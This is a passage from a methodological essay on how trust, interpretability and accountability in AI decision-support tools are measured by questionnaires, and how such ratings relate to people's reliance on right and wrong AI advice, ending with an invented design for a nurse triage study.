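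The ratings measure how legitimate citizens find each arrangement, but don't test whether it works. Citizens were the most popular choice for who should demand an account, but Wang and colleagues doubt that they have the channels or the technical knowledge to do it. The participants were also in the position of someone affected by a decision. An official who uses the system every day might object to being held accountable for software she can't inspect or change.

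### Can opinions establish accountability?

The most basic objection to all these questions is that they measure opinions, while accountability is a fact about institutions. Whether a bank is accountable for refusing a loan depends on whether it kept a record of the decision, whether the applicant can appeal and whether anyone can overturn the refusal or penalise the bank. If every loan officer agreed that the process was accountable but the bank had kept no records, the applicant would still have no record to base an appeal on.

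*Accountability in artificial intelligence* describes the institutional side more precisely, defining accountability as answerability, which requires recognised authority, the possibility of interrogation and limits on power. An investigator would check these conditions by looking at contracts, procedures and past cases. AI makes the conditions harder to meet. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that handing important functions to computers erodes accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, revisit her argument and look for the difficulties that machine learning adds. A questionnaire can't detect these difficulties if the users don't know about them.

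This objection defeats claims such as "users rated the tool as highly accountable, so it is", but it is weaker against using a survey to find out how a rule works in practice. For example, a hospital's policy may require doctors to explain every decision to overrule the software, while the committee that should read the explanations never meets. The doctors would know this, and a factual question, such as whether anyone has asked them to explain a decision in the past month, would reveal it better than a rating of how accountable they feel.

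The main argument for asking about feelings is that people act on what they believe. Hall and colleagues, following Tetlock, describe accountability as a state of mind rather than a state of affairs. Two employees under the same rules can expect very different things, and each will act on their own expectations. These expectations are also connected to institutions. In one field study in the review, closer monitoring by managers increased felt accountability.

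The evidence for this defence comes largely from experiments in which researchers told people they would have to justify themselves. The evidence is weaker for questionnaire scores. Kuo and colleagues measured felt accountability among the fitness-centre employees and, a month later, asked how carefully they thought about their work. The two correlated at 0.36, but the relation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age, gender, time in the job and personality. The relation appeared only among employees whose supervisors inspired them and encouraged new ideas. The employees also rated their own thinking, so the positive result is not evidence of better decisions.

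The defence also covers only some of the questions. Doctors' sense of their own accountability is worth measuring even if they are mistaken about the rules, because what they expect to answer for can affect how carefully they check a recommendation. Their opinion of whether the supplier is accountable is not comparable evidence about the supplier. It can still matter, because doctors who believe that the supplier will answer for errors may check less.

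Comparing the rules with the questionnaire answers shows where accountability fails. If a hospital reviews decisions but its doctors don't expect it to, patients can still get an error corrected, but the review doesn't prevent the error. If the doctors expect a review that doesn't exist, they may well be careful, at least until they notice that no one reviews their decisions.

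## What happens when questions are borrowed, reworded and mixed?

The evidence for a questionnaire comes from particular people answering particular statements. If a researcher changes the items from Jian and colleagues, the new set may measure trust as well as the original, or better, but citing the original shows only where the questions came from.

Researchers often modify trust questionnaires. In a survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 32 papers used a trust questionnaire with several questions, and 19 of them (59%) had modified it. Eight papers cut questions, and four changed words, for example replacing "system" with "decision aid". Eight didn't report what they had changed, and none of the 19 validated the modified questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues cite the 59% as an estimate for all publications, but 32 papers is a small sample. Even if it were random, the true share could be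 anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

Research on fairness has the same problem. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of how fair people find algorithmic decisions. Fifteen reused or adapted earlier questions, mostly from research on fairness at work, and only one study had even partly validated its measure.

Vereschak and colleagues warn that replacing a single word can invalidate a trust questionnaire. In other questionnaires, rewording made a large difference to the SIPA scale but no significant difference to average SUS scores, so it is hard to tell in advance which changes will matter.

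### Does it matter what the tool is called?

The simplest change is to rename the thing that people rate. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) reports two experiments on this. In one, 397 people rated the properties of a system that the researchers described with one of ten terms. On a five-point scale of competence, a "decision support system" scored 0.56 points lower than "artificial intelligence", and an "algorithm" 0.23 lower. But the term made no significant difference when people judged whether the system or a human would be better at 13 specific tasks.

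In the other experiment, people read about an automated decision at work, such as assigning a maintenance job, and answered one question about how much they trusted the system to do it well. They trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence", although people in the first experiment had thought the algorithm was the less competent of the two. A seven-item scale of procedural justice showed no effect of the name. The researchers suggest that names may matter less when a score combines several items, but the justice scale also covered a different topic, so the number of items may not be the reason.

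Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) found in two preregistered studies that people preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot" (*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*).

The participants who rated trust were given little more than a term and a short description. People who have just spent half an hour with a tool know more about it, so a label in the questionnaire probably affects them less. If everyone in a study sees the same label, it can't explain a difference between two versions of the tool. The risk is greater when a researcher compares scores from studies that used different labels. Scharowski and colleagues provide evidence for the "AI" wording of the TIAS, but all their participants saw that wording, so the study doesn't show whether "system" would have produced the same scores.

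### Ten of the twelve TIAS items

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) made several changes at once. ContextBuddy is an AI assistant that suggests which information a security analyst should look at when checking an alert about a possible network attack. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used intrusion detection software before, classified four alerts in each of three conditions: with all the information, with only what ContextBuddy had selected, and with a selection they could change.

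After each condition, participants rated ten TIAS items. The researchers had replaced "system" with "AI", left out the items on security and integrity, and added explanations in brackets to three of the remaining items.

"The system provides security" may have been left out because the phrase has a second meaning when the tool is meant to detect attacks. Leaving out the statement about integrity removes one of the few favourable statements about honesty, although the unfavourable ones about deception and underhanded behaviour remain.

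Dropping two trust items also leaves five trust items and five distrust items. This is an improvement in one respect. Someone who answers 7 to everything now scores exactly 4, the midpoint, instead of 4.5. However, the distrust items now make up half of the score instead of five twelfths. Suppose a user is lukewarm about a tool, answering 4 to every trust item, but sees nothing deceptive or harmful in it and answers 1 to every distrust item:

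full TIAS: (7 × 4 + 5 × 7) / 12 = 5.25

ten items: (5 × 4 + 5 × 7) / 10 = 5.50

The published means were 5.23 with all the information, 4.95 with ContextBuddy's selection and 4.94 with the adjustable selection. Dropping two items can therefore shift a score by almost as much as the largest difference between the conditions. The shift doesn't undermine comparisons within the study, since everyone answered the same ten items, but it does make the means unsuitable for comparison with full TIAS scores. (The list of items comes without a scoring rule. If the distrust answers were not reversed, a consistent user would score close to 4 whether they trusted the AI or not, so means of about 5 fit reverse scoring better.)

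The explanations in brackets could change what people agree to. "Deceptive" normally implies an intention to mislead, but the added text, "could mislead, e.g., by providing false or misleading information", also fits a tool that is sometimes wrong but not designed to mislead. A participant who had noticed a mistake might agree with the new item but not the original, which would raise distrust scores and turn an item about intentions into one about accuracy. Explaining "wary" as "cautious or hesitant when using the AI" could have a similar effect, because caution is good practice for a security analyst. But few people have a clear idea of what "underhanded" software would be, so an explanation may make their answers less random. Interviewing a few participants about how they understood the items would show which effect is stronger.

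Singh and colleagues told participants to rate this specific AI and its explanations for the task, not AI in general. That makes the ratings less ambiguous, but a participant could still trust the explanations and doubt ContextBuddy's choice of information.

Keeping the original wording can also cause problems. The study measured mental load with an existing questionnaire whose statements include "The design of this task was very inconvenient for learning". Participants were classifying alerts, so they had to decide what "learning" meant. Adapting that statement would have been reasonable if the researchers had then tested the new wording.

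### Speed as trust, and five points or seven

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people play a loan approval game with advice from two AI models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation and then rated trust and perceived interpretability, which Sunny calls explainability.

The description of the trust scale is inconsistent. It refers to five-point items "ranging from 1 (Strongly Disagree) to 7 (Strongly Agree)", but the printed answer options run from 5 to 1. The results table also gives the range as 1 to 5, so the scale probably had five points. The table below converts the means to a 0-to-100 scale to show how much they change depending on whether the scale had five or seven points.

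| Explanation | Mean trust | If the scale ran from 1 to 5 | If it ran from 1 to 7 | Mean explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 50 | 33 | 2.81 |
| Feature importance | 3.51 | 63 | 42 | 3.42 |
| Contextual | 3.87 | 72 | 48 | 3.76 |
| Interactive | 4.22 | 81 | 54 | 4.15 |

People who saw interactive explanations trusted the tools a good deal on a five-point scale but were close to neutral on a seven-point scale. The order of the four conditions is the same on either scale.

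It is harder to tell how many points the explainability scale had, because the methods section and the results table say five and the appendix says seven. If trust was measured on a five-point scale and explainability on a seven-point scale, their similar means of 4.22 and 4.15 would represent quite different levels of approval.

The trust scale closely follows the eight items by Hoffman and colleagues, including "The [tool] is efficient in that it works very quickly". This item is defensible because speed is part of how well a tool performs, but a fast tool can be wrong, and a user can trust a slow one. If a faster server raised the answers to this item from 2 to 5 and changed nothing else, the trust score would rise by 3/8 = 0.375 points, slightly more than the difference between contextual and interactive explanations (0.35). Nothing in the study suggests that speed caused this difference,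 but the average alone isn't enough to rule it out.

Sunny credits the explainability items to a framework for evaluating explanations, but the seven printed statements closely match Hoffman and colleagues' explanation satisfaction scale. The only item from that scale that Sunny leaves out is about knowing when to trust the tool. The omission helped this study because the item would have put a question about trust into the measure of interpretability.

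### When two scores rise together

In the loan study, mean trust and mean explainability scores correlate at 0.999 across the four conditions. This is weak evidence about individual users, because averages usually correlate more strongly than individual answers and each condition had only about four people. Still, the two scales may have measured the same thing.

Sunny interprets the results as evidence that better explanations increase trust. That interpretation requires the two scales to measure different things (discriminant validity). If both mostly measured how much people liked the tool, their scores could rise together even if interpretability had no effect on trust. Mixing items makes the problem worse. For example, the NeuroViz trust score includes a rating of transparency, so a more transparent display could raise the score even if trust stayed the same.

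A first step is to correlate the two scores across users and apply the correction for unreliability, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose trust and interpretability correlate at 0.75, and the scales have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80:

true correlation = 0.75 / √(0.85 × 0.80) = 0.75 / 0.825 ≈ 0.91

With these reliabilities, two measures of exactly the same construct would correlate at only about 0.82, so the observed correlation of 0.75 is close to the maximum. Correcting for unreliability raises the estimated shared variance from 56% (0.75²) to 83%, which leaves less room for two constructs.

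Small samples make the corrected value very uncertain. If 30 people had answered, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation would run from about 0.53 to 0.87, or from 0.65 to 1.06 after the same correction. Because the corrected interval includes 1, the highest possible true correlation, the data would be compatible with either one construct or two clearly different ones. With 300 people, the corrected interval would be roughly 0.84 to 0.97.

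Trust and interpretability scores could have a correlation of 0.91 even if the two are different, because understanding a tool could cause people to trust it. A better test is to change something that should affect only one of them. For instance, telling users that a tool's accuracy has fallen should lower their trust but not their understanding of how it works. If both scores fell equally, the scales would probably be measuring users' general opinion of the tool.

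### How a good impression spreads

When people haven't thought about a question, they often answer it based on their overall opinion of the tool. Psychologists call this a halo effect. A user who likes a clear, attractive screen may agree that the tool is reliable, that its explanation is complete and that its makers are responsible, without checking any of these.

The questionnaire's format adds to the correlation between trust and interpretability scores. Trust and interpretability items typically appear one after another with the same answer options, and most are favourable to the tool. Someone who tends to agree, or who avoids the ends of a scale, will do so on both sets.

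Suppose general liking accounts for 50% of the variance in each of two scores, answering habits account for another 10%, and the remaining 40% is not shared. The scores will correlate at 0.60 even though the specific qualities they are meant to measure are unrelated. With the reliabilities used above, the correction would raise this to 0.73. The formula assumes that only random error distorts the scores, so it magnifies any correlation that comes from liking or answering habits. Cronbach's alpha does not reveal the problem, because it counts both as reliable variance.

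In a pilot study, Tolsdorf and colleagues adapted a workplace fairness questionnaire for AI chatbots and gave it to 122 people in the US. The original has separate dimensions, but the adapted items formed a single factor with adequate reliability. A halo effect may explain this. Employees know something about their employer's procedures and how their manager treats them, but most chatbot users know little about how a chatbot produces its answers, so the participants may have had only a general impression to report.

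But rewording can't be the whole problem. In the same pilot, a validated trust scale written for intelligent systems produced three factors instead of its original four, and a validated AI literacy scale performed so badly that the researchers discarded it. A sample of 122 is small for factor analysis, so some of these failures may be chance. They still show that even an intact questionnaire needs checking when the people or the technology change.

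### Can one item stand for one quality?

Researchers who want to cover many qualities with few questions may use one item for each. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues did this with the PT-LLM-8 in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*. Its eight items cover truthfulness, privacy, fairness, safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. They tested it on 752 people in the UK, who rated the language model they used most on a scale from 0 to 10.

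The list therefore includes both transparency and accountability, but the transparency item fits its name better. It is about whether the model will "provide clear explanations about how their responses are generated". The accountability item is about whether the model will "use my feedback to address errors and biases effectively". "Responsiveness to feedback" would be a more accurate name for this item, because a company could use feedback to improve its product without answering to anyone for the harm its errors had caused.

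The eight items formed one factor with an alpha of 0.90. Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend using the total score and also looking at single items, but with caution because the items share so much variance. The items may still measure partly separate qualities. In the confirmatory analysis, the general factor explained 47% of the variance in the transparency item and 42% in the accountability item. The rest is random error and variance specific to each item. If each item had a reliability of 0.75, the item-specific variance would be 28% of the total for transparency and 33% for accountability. We can't check that assumed reliability because participants answered each question only once.

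The one-factor model also needed extra parameters. It has 17 degrees of freedom, whereas a plain one-factor model for eight items has 20, so it must allow three pairs of items to correlate beyond what the general factor explains. Even with these parameters, its RMSEA was 0.09. The researchers argue from simulations that such a value can occur by chance, but 95% of their simulated values were between about 0.05 and 0.08. The items may therefore contain more structure than a single score can represent.

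Answers to the items may correlate partly because the items share the same wording. Participants first read the question "To what extent do you trust your primary LLM?" (large language model), and every item then began with "I trust my primary LLM will". Repeating "I trust" eight times encourages people to report the same overall attitude. It also makes perceived trustworthiness, which the researchers set out to measure, harder to distinguish from trust. A version with plain statements, such as "My LLM explains clearly how it generates its responses", would show how much of the general factor depends on this opening.

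People did rate the items differently, averaging 7.95 for performing well across topics but only 5.93 for handling personal data securely. Averages can differ like this even when all eight items form a single factor. A single factor means only that people who rate one quality higher than other people do also tend to rate the rest higher. Comparing averages between items is still risky, because some statements are easier to agree with than others.

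Comparing the same item before and after a change to the tool is safer. If clearer explanations raise the transparency item by two points and leave the other seven unchanged, the average of all eight rises by only 0.25, but the individual scores show which item caused the rise. If all eight items rise by about the same amount, the higher transparency score is not evidence that people noticed the explanations in particular.

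### Do the items work the same way for novices and experts?

A comparison between groups requires the items to work the same way in each of them, which is called measurement invariance. In a factor model, a person's answer to an item is

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The intercept sets how high people answer at a given level of trust, and the loading sets how much the answer changes when trust changes. Both can differ between groups.

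Experts may be reluctant to agree with the loan study's item that they can count on the tool to be correct all the time. If they answered it two points lower than novices who trusted the tool equally, and answered the other seven items the same way, their average would be 0.25 points lower. A researcher would conclude that the experts trusted the tool less, when the experts had only read the statement more literally.

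A difference in loadings distorts the measured effect of a design change. Suppose an explanation raises trust by one point among both novices and experts, but an item's loading is 1 for novices and 0.5 for experts. The novices' answers will rise by one point and the experts' by half a point, so the explanation will seem to work twice as well for novices. Sunny reports that explanations influenced novices most. That may be true, but 15 people, divided by familiarity with AI and by type of explanation, are far too few to check whether the items worked the same way for everyone.

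Researchers test invariance by fitting a series of factor models to both groups, each requiring more parameters to be equal across the groups. They accept a stricter model if it fits almost as well as the one before it.

| Level | What the model requires to be equal | What it allows researchers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the general structure |
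| Metric | Also the loadings | How trust relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of trust |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Observed scores, with the same amount of error in each group |

Yankouskaya and colleagues carried out all four steps for men and women. The CFI stayed between 0.955 and 0.957, so it changed by no more than 0.002, well within their limit of 0.01. This is good evidence that the PT-LLM-8 works similarly for both groups. However, the RMSEA was above 0.08 in every model, so the one-factor model doesn't describe either group perfectly.

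The researchers did not run the same test for novices and experts. With frequency of use and helpfulness held constant, each extra point of self-rated competence with a language model was associated with a score about 1.5 points higher on the 80-point total. Competent users may find these models more trustworthy. They may also understand a statement such as "perform well across different topics" differently, because they have tried more topics or write better prompts.

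Comparisons between tools depend on the same assumption. Predictable output is desirable in a risk calculator, but a user can trust a chatbot that words its answers differently every time. An item on predictability would then lower the chatbot's trust score for a reason unrelated to trust.

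## Do the answers predict what people do with the advice?

If a questionnaire measures trust, people with higher scores should follow a tool's advice more often, other things being equal. To check this, researchers also have to measure what people do, and there are several ways to do so, which can give very different numbers for the same behaviour.

### Counting reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

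agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

The rate at which people agree with a tool can't by itself show that they rely on it, because people also agree with advice that had no effect on them. Suppose a doctor and a tool each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, independently of each other, and the doctor never sees the tool's answers. Both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they will agree 68% of the time. A doctor who is right 90% of the time would agree with the tool 74% of the time, also without relying on it.

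Most researchers therefore ask for one decision before showing the advice and another afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this procedure in 20 of them. It lets researchers focus on the cases in which the person and the tool disagreed at first:

switch rate = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions with initial disagreement

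The switch rate shows whether people change their minds after seeing the advice, but not whether they should have. Someone who adopts only the right advice can have the same switch rate as someone who adopts only the wrong advice. Telling them apart takes two more rates:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / wrong advice given

under-reliance = right advice rejected / right advice given

Appropriate reliance means that both rates are low, but researchers disagree about which cases belong in the denominators. In the table's invented example, one doctor makes 100 yes-or-no decisions using a tool that is right in 80 of them.

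| Doctor's first decision and the advice | Cases | Final decisions that match the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Same, both right | 65 | 65 |
| Same, both wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Different, tool right | 15 | 9 |
| Different, tool wrong | 15 | 6 |

The agreement rate is 85% and the switch rate is 15/30 = 50%. Over-reliance has three possible values:

out of all wrong advice: (5 + 6) / 20 = 55%

out of wrong advice that the doctor first disagreed with: 6 / 15 = 40%

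out of all initial disagreements: 6 / 30 = 20%

Raees and Papangelis list the last version among their formulas, but published studies also use the other two. The 40% best shows the tool's influence, because the doctor would have made the five shared errors anyway. For under-reliance, the same three choices give 7.5%, 40% and 20%. A reader can't compare over-reliance between two studies without checking which denominator each used.

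Some studies instead report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that they correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of their initially correct decisions that they keep when the advice is wrong. In yes-or-no tasks, the first equals 100% minus under-reliance and the second equals 100% minus over-reliance, both calculated from disagreements, so both are 60% here.

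### How closely trust and use are related

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that recorded both trust ratings and dependence, their term for using automation or acting on its recommendations. The average correlation across people was "quite low". An earlier version of the review gives a figure. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports a weighted average of 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in use. (The discussion in the same chapter puts it at 0.13.)

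Patton counts 14 articles on trust and dependence in general. The table of results has 25 correlations with use, reliance or compliance, from ten articles. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest comes from only six people, and its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.24 to 0.97. One article, by Chien and colleagues, supplies half of the total sample size, apparently because the same participants count more than once. The weighted average of the remaining correlations is about 0.10. Another article left out a correlation that wasn't significant, which probably makes the average slightly too high. The exact average is therefore uncertain, but nothing in the table suggests that it is large.

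Patton found a somewhat closer relation between trust and monitoring. People who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average comes from three correlations in two small studies, so it only weakly supports Patton's suggestion that eye movements may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

These correlations compare people with one another. Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence when reliability improved. The two findings are compatible because a better tool can raise everyone's trust and use, even if the most trusting people aren't the ones who use it most. A researcher who compares two versions of a tool can therefore take higher trust as a sign that people will probably use the better version more, but would overestimate the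 difference in use by assuming that it rises as much as trust.

The same seems to be true when a tool gets worse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies and concludes that reliance doesn't consistently fall as much as reported trust. Only one of the six deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured their reliance afterwards, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

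Mixing differences between conditions with differences among people in the same condition can be misleading. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, trust correlated positively with following the AI's advice overall (0.425), but negatively within each of the three conditions (−0.17 to −0.35). This could happen if the conditions that raised trust also raised agreement with the AI, but a complete reversal is unusual enough that I would want to see it replicated.

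### Clinicians who accepted half of the wrong advice

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recorded each participant's choice and trust rating for every AI recommendation. The participants were 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their credentials. Each participant judged 21 short fictional cases. The AI recommendation was correct in ten of them and deliberately wrong in the other 11.

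For each case, participants first accepted or rejected the recommendation. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was right, and gained or lost ten points depending on their choice.

| | Missing choices counted as rejections | Missing choices left out |
|---|---|---|
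| Wrong advice accepted | 374 of 748 (50.0%) | 374 of 724 (51.7%) |
| Right advice rejected | 112 of 680 (16.5%) | 86 of 654 (13.1%) |

The two columns differ because 50 choices are missing, all from the half of the participants who had only 45 seconds per case. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections, assuming that anyone who trusted the advice enough would have accepted it in time. This is doubtful, because the participants rated their trust in all 50 cases and the question about accepting came first, so they evidently had time to answer it. Their ratings could also have shown whether they distrusted the advice. Counting the missing choices as rejections makes little difference to over-reliance but raises under-reliance by about a quarter.

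Choudhury and colleagues averaged the three ratings into a trust composite, which had an alpha of 0.87 to 0.96 depending on the case. The composite was 0.77 points lower for wrong advice than for right advice (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), after adjustment for factors including how difficult people found the case. They conclude that lower trust in wrong advice doesn't necessarily mean people will reject it.

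This is true of the averages, but they don't show that anyone acted against their own rating. Suppose ratings and choices matched perfectly, with everyone who accepted a recommendation rating it 5.0 and everyone who rejected it rating it 2.7. Because clinicians accepted 83.5% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, average trust would be 4.62 for right advice and 3.85 for wrong advice, a difference of 0.77. The clinicians may have accepted wrong advice despite their doubts, or they may have had no doubts about the half they accepted.

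People who are fooled need better information about the case, while people who go along with advice they distrust may need more time or an easier way to object. The researchers could distinguish the two groups by testing whether each rating predicted the choice that went with it, but they didn't report such a test. It would also have unfairly favored the composite, because one of its three questions is about how likely people are to act on the recommendation, and they answered it just after deciding whether to accept it.

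The clinicians' choices also distinguished right from wrong advice at least as well as their ratings did. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong advice corresponds to roughly 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for the trust composite, though only the trust figure is adjusted for other influences. The clinicians made the right choice in 66% of cases, using a tool that was right in only 48%. Few hospitals would buy such an inaccurate tool, and people who expect a more accurate one may check its advice less.

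### A trust rating before the next decision

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether trust ratings predicted individual decisions. Each participant solved 30 problems. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and chose again. After learning the correct answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task.

The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem, if the person's first answer to that problem differed from the AI's, so the rating came before the choice it was supposed to predict. In the TAIGHA study and the study of clinicians, people rated their trust after choosing.

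In two of the three experiments, 30 people answered science questions with an AI whose stated confidence was either accurate or too high. In the third, 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms.

| Behaviour on the next problem | Correlation with trust, lowest to highest of the three experiments |
|---|---|
| Switching to the AI's answer | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Accepting a wrong answer | 0.50 to 0.78 |
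| Rejecting a right answer | −0.74 to −0.90 |

These correlations are far higher than Patton's 0.15, but they are not comparable because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all decisions by trust rating, calculated the switch rate for each group, and correlated those rates with trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the switch rate rises in a straight line from 20% at a trust rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10, with the same number of decisions at each rating. The correlation would be 1.0 across the 11 groups but 0.26 across individual decisions.

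The doctors' results are consistent with a link about as strong as the correlation of 0.35 between TAIGHA trust and switching. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. If half of the decisions fell into each group, the correlations across decisions would be about 0.24 for wrong diagnoses and 0.28 for right ones.

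A correlation of this size can still be useful. Doctors were about three times as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when they reported high trust, a large difference for one question that takes a few seconds to answer. The study can't show that trust caused the difference, because people rated their trust just after seeing whether the AI had been right, and its recent record could have influenced both the rating and the next decision. The results also pool everyone's decisions, so they may partly reflect stable differences between sceptical and trusting people rather than changes within a person.

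The researchers then used the ratings to decide when to intervene. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer, which made people 13% to 31% less likely to reject right answers at those moments. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong, which made people 10% to 23% less likely to accept wrong answers. Showing the same explanations all the time generally helped less. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when trust was low.

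These results support the rating more directly than the correlations do, because they show that it identified moments when people were prone to a particular kind of mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from interaction records alone, but couldn't do so accurately enough to find moments of low and high trust. People's answers evidently contained information that was hard to recover from their behavior.

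### Which explanations excuse the questionnaire?

The usual defence of a weak correlation is that an attitude such as trust need not lead to reliance, and there are clear examples. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who doubted AI answers but used them heavily because AI was available at two in the morning and nobody judged them for asking. The students trusted teaching assistants more but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent.

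In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Across the experiments, self-reports mostly tracked reliance. When the two differed, people's judgements were usually more sensitive to the quality of the advice than their behaviour was.

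Low ratings from these people accurately reflect that they noticed the assistant was bad, so the weak correlation with behaviour doesn't count against the questionnaire as a measure of trust. But researchers still can't conclude from low ratings that users are safe from bad advice. If they used this explanation for every weak correlation, no result could ever count against a trust questionnaire, so they need some evidence of what else influenced the behaviour.

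Self-confidence and workload are the best-supported candidates for explaining why trust ratings may not predict whether people follow advice. In Patton's experiments, which included managing a simulated warehouse and detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Suppose one doctor rates her trust in a tool at 5 and her confidence in her own diagnosis at 6, while another rates them at 3 and 2. The second doctor trusts the tool less but has more reason to follow it. Researchers who measured only trust would expect the first doctor to follow the tool more, and might blame the questionnaire when she didn't.

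When people have too much to do, workload can predict their use of automation better than trust does. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators handle four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators filled in the full TIAS after each of four five-minute trials. Their scores predicted neither how long they used the automation nor whether they switched it on when prompted. They were more likely to switch it on when prompted if they reported a higher workload.

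With 17 participants, the study would probably have missed a correlation below about 0.6 between participants' trust and their use of the automation, so it is weak evidence that trust had no effect. The aviators also used the automation about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, so their use was unlikely to depend on their opinion of it.

Researchers need to test this explanation before using it to defend the questionnaire. They can measure self-confidence and workload alongside trust, and check whether trust predicts reliance among people who are similar in both. If it still doesn't, these two influences don't explain the questionnaire's failure to predict reliance, though others might.

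Correlations are also weak because researchers often compare a general rating with a specific choice. A doctor may generally trust a tool but reject its advice about a patient whose scan is blurred. Before the cases began, Choudhury and colleagues asked participants the same three questions about AI in general. Each extra point on that general score was associated with only 0.07 points more trust in a particular recommendation (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.26). If general trust barely predicts trust in a single recommendation, it is unlikely to predict what people do with that recommendation.

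A trust rating can also be too broad. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people approved or rejected a proposal before and after talking to an AI. Of several kinds of trust, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision when the researchers controlled for the first, and it did so modestly (β = 0.21, p = 0.04). Averaging all the kinds of trust into one score could have hidden this relation.

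A mismatch of this kind may explain a weak correlation, but a general questionnaire is still the wrong instrument if the goal is to predict individual choices. It would be fairer to compare a general score with a person's switch rate over many cases, and a rating of one recommendation with the decision about that recommendation.

Random error lowers correlations too, and it affects behaviour as well as questionnaires. If a participant disagrees with the tool only four times, one accidental click changes the switch rate by 25 percentage points. But error can't explain most of the gap in Patton's review. With a reliability of 0.90 for trust and only 0.50 for behaviour, the correction for unreliability raises a correlation of 0.15 to

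0.15 / √(0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.22

For the true correlation to be 0.50, the reliability of the behavioural measure would have to be 0.10, meaning that 90% of the measured differences between people in their use of automation would be random. That is hard to believe of studies that recorded many decisions per person. A questionnaire too unreliable to predict behaviour is a bad questionnaire, so error in its answers doesn't excuse a low correlation. Error in the behavioural measure would be a legitimate explanation, and researchers can check for it by calculating each person's switch rate separately for odd and even cases and correlating the two.

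Even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance wouldn't show that people rely on a tool appropriately. Suppose a redesign raises trust, and users now switch to the tool's answer in ten more of every 100 cases where they disagree with it. If they are no better at telling good advice from bad, and the tool is right in 70 of those 100, the ten extra switches correct seven mistakes and cause three. If the tool is right in only 30, they correct three and cause seven, even though the trust score rises by the same amount.

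## How should a short questionnaire be designed, analysed and reported?

A short questionnaire is most useful in a study that also records what people decide and tests what they understand. An invented example shows how to fit all three into one session.

A group of hospitals has a triage tool that recommends one of five levels of urgency for each emergency department patient. The hospitals want to know whether the tool works better if it also shows the three findings that most influenced its recommendation. Researchers randomly assign 180 nurses to a version with or without these reasons. Each nurse judges 20 written cases for which senior doctors have already agreed on the right level. The tool is wrong in five of them. For each case, the nurse picks a level, sees the recommendation and picks again. After the last case, there is time for about twelve questions.

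### Choosing the questions

| Construct | Questions | Measure to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The three S-TIAS items | Switching to the tool's level, counted separately for right and wrong recommendations |
| Perceived interpretability | "I understood why the assistant recommended each level"; "I could tell when a recommendation was likely to be wrong" | Predicting the tool's answer to changed cases; wrong recommendations caught |
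| Felt accountability | "I will have to explain my decisions to a senior nurse"; "A wrong decision today could have consequences for me" | Share of decisions for which the nurse writes down a reason in an optional field |
| Workload | Mental demand, temporal demand and frustration from the NASA-TLX | Time per case |
| Usability | The two UMUX-Lite items | Completing three set operations without help |

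The S-TIAS and the UMUX-Lite are best used complete and unchanged, because the evidence for them comes from people who answered those exact questions. McGrath and colleagues tested the S-TIAS with the words "the AI assistant", so it is better to call the tool an AI assistant throughout the session than to reword the items.

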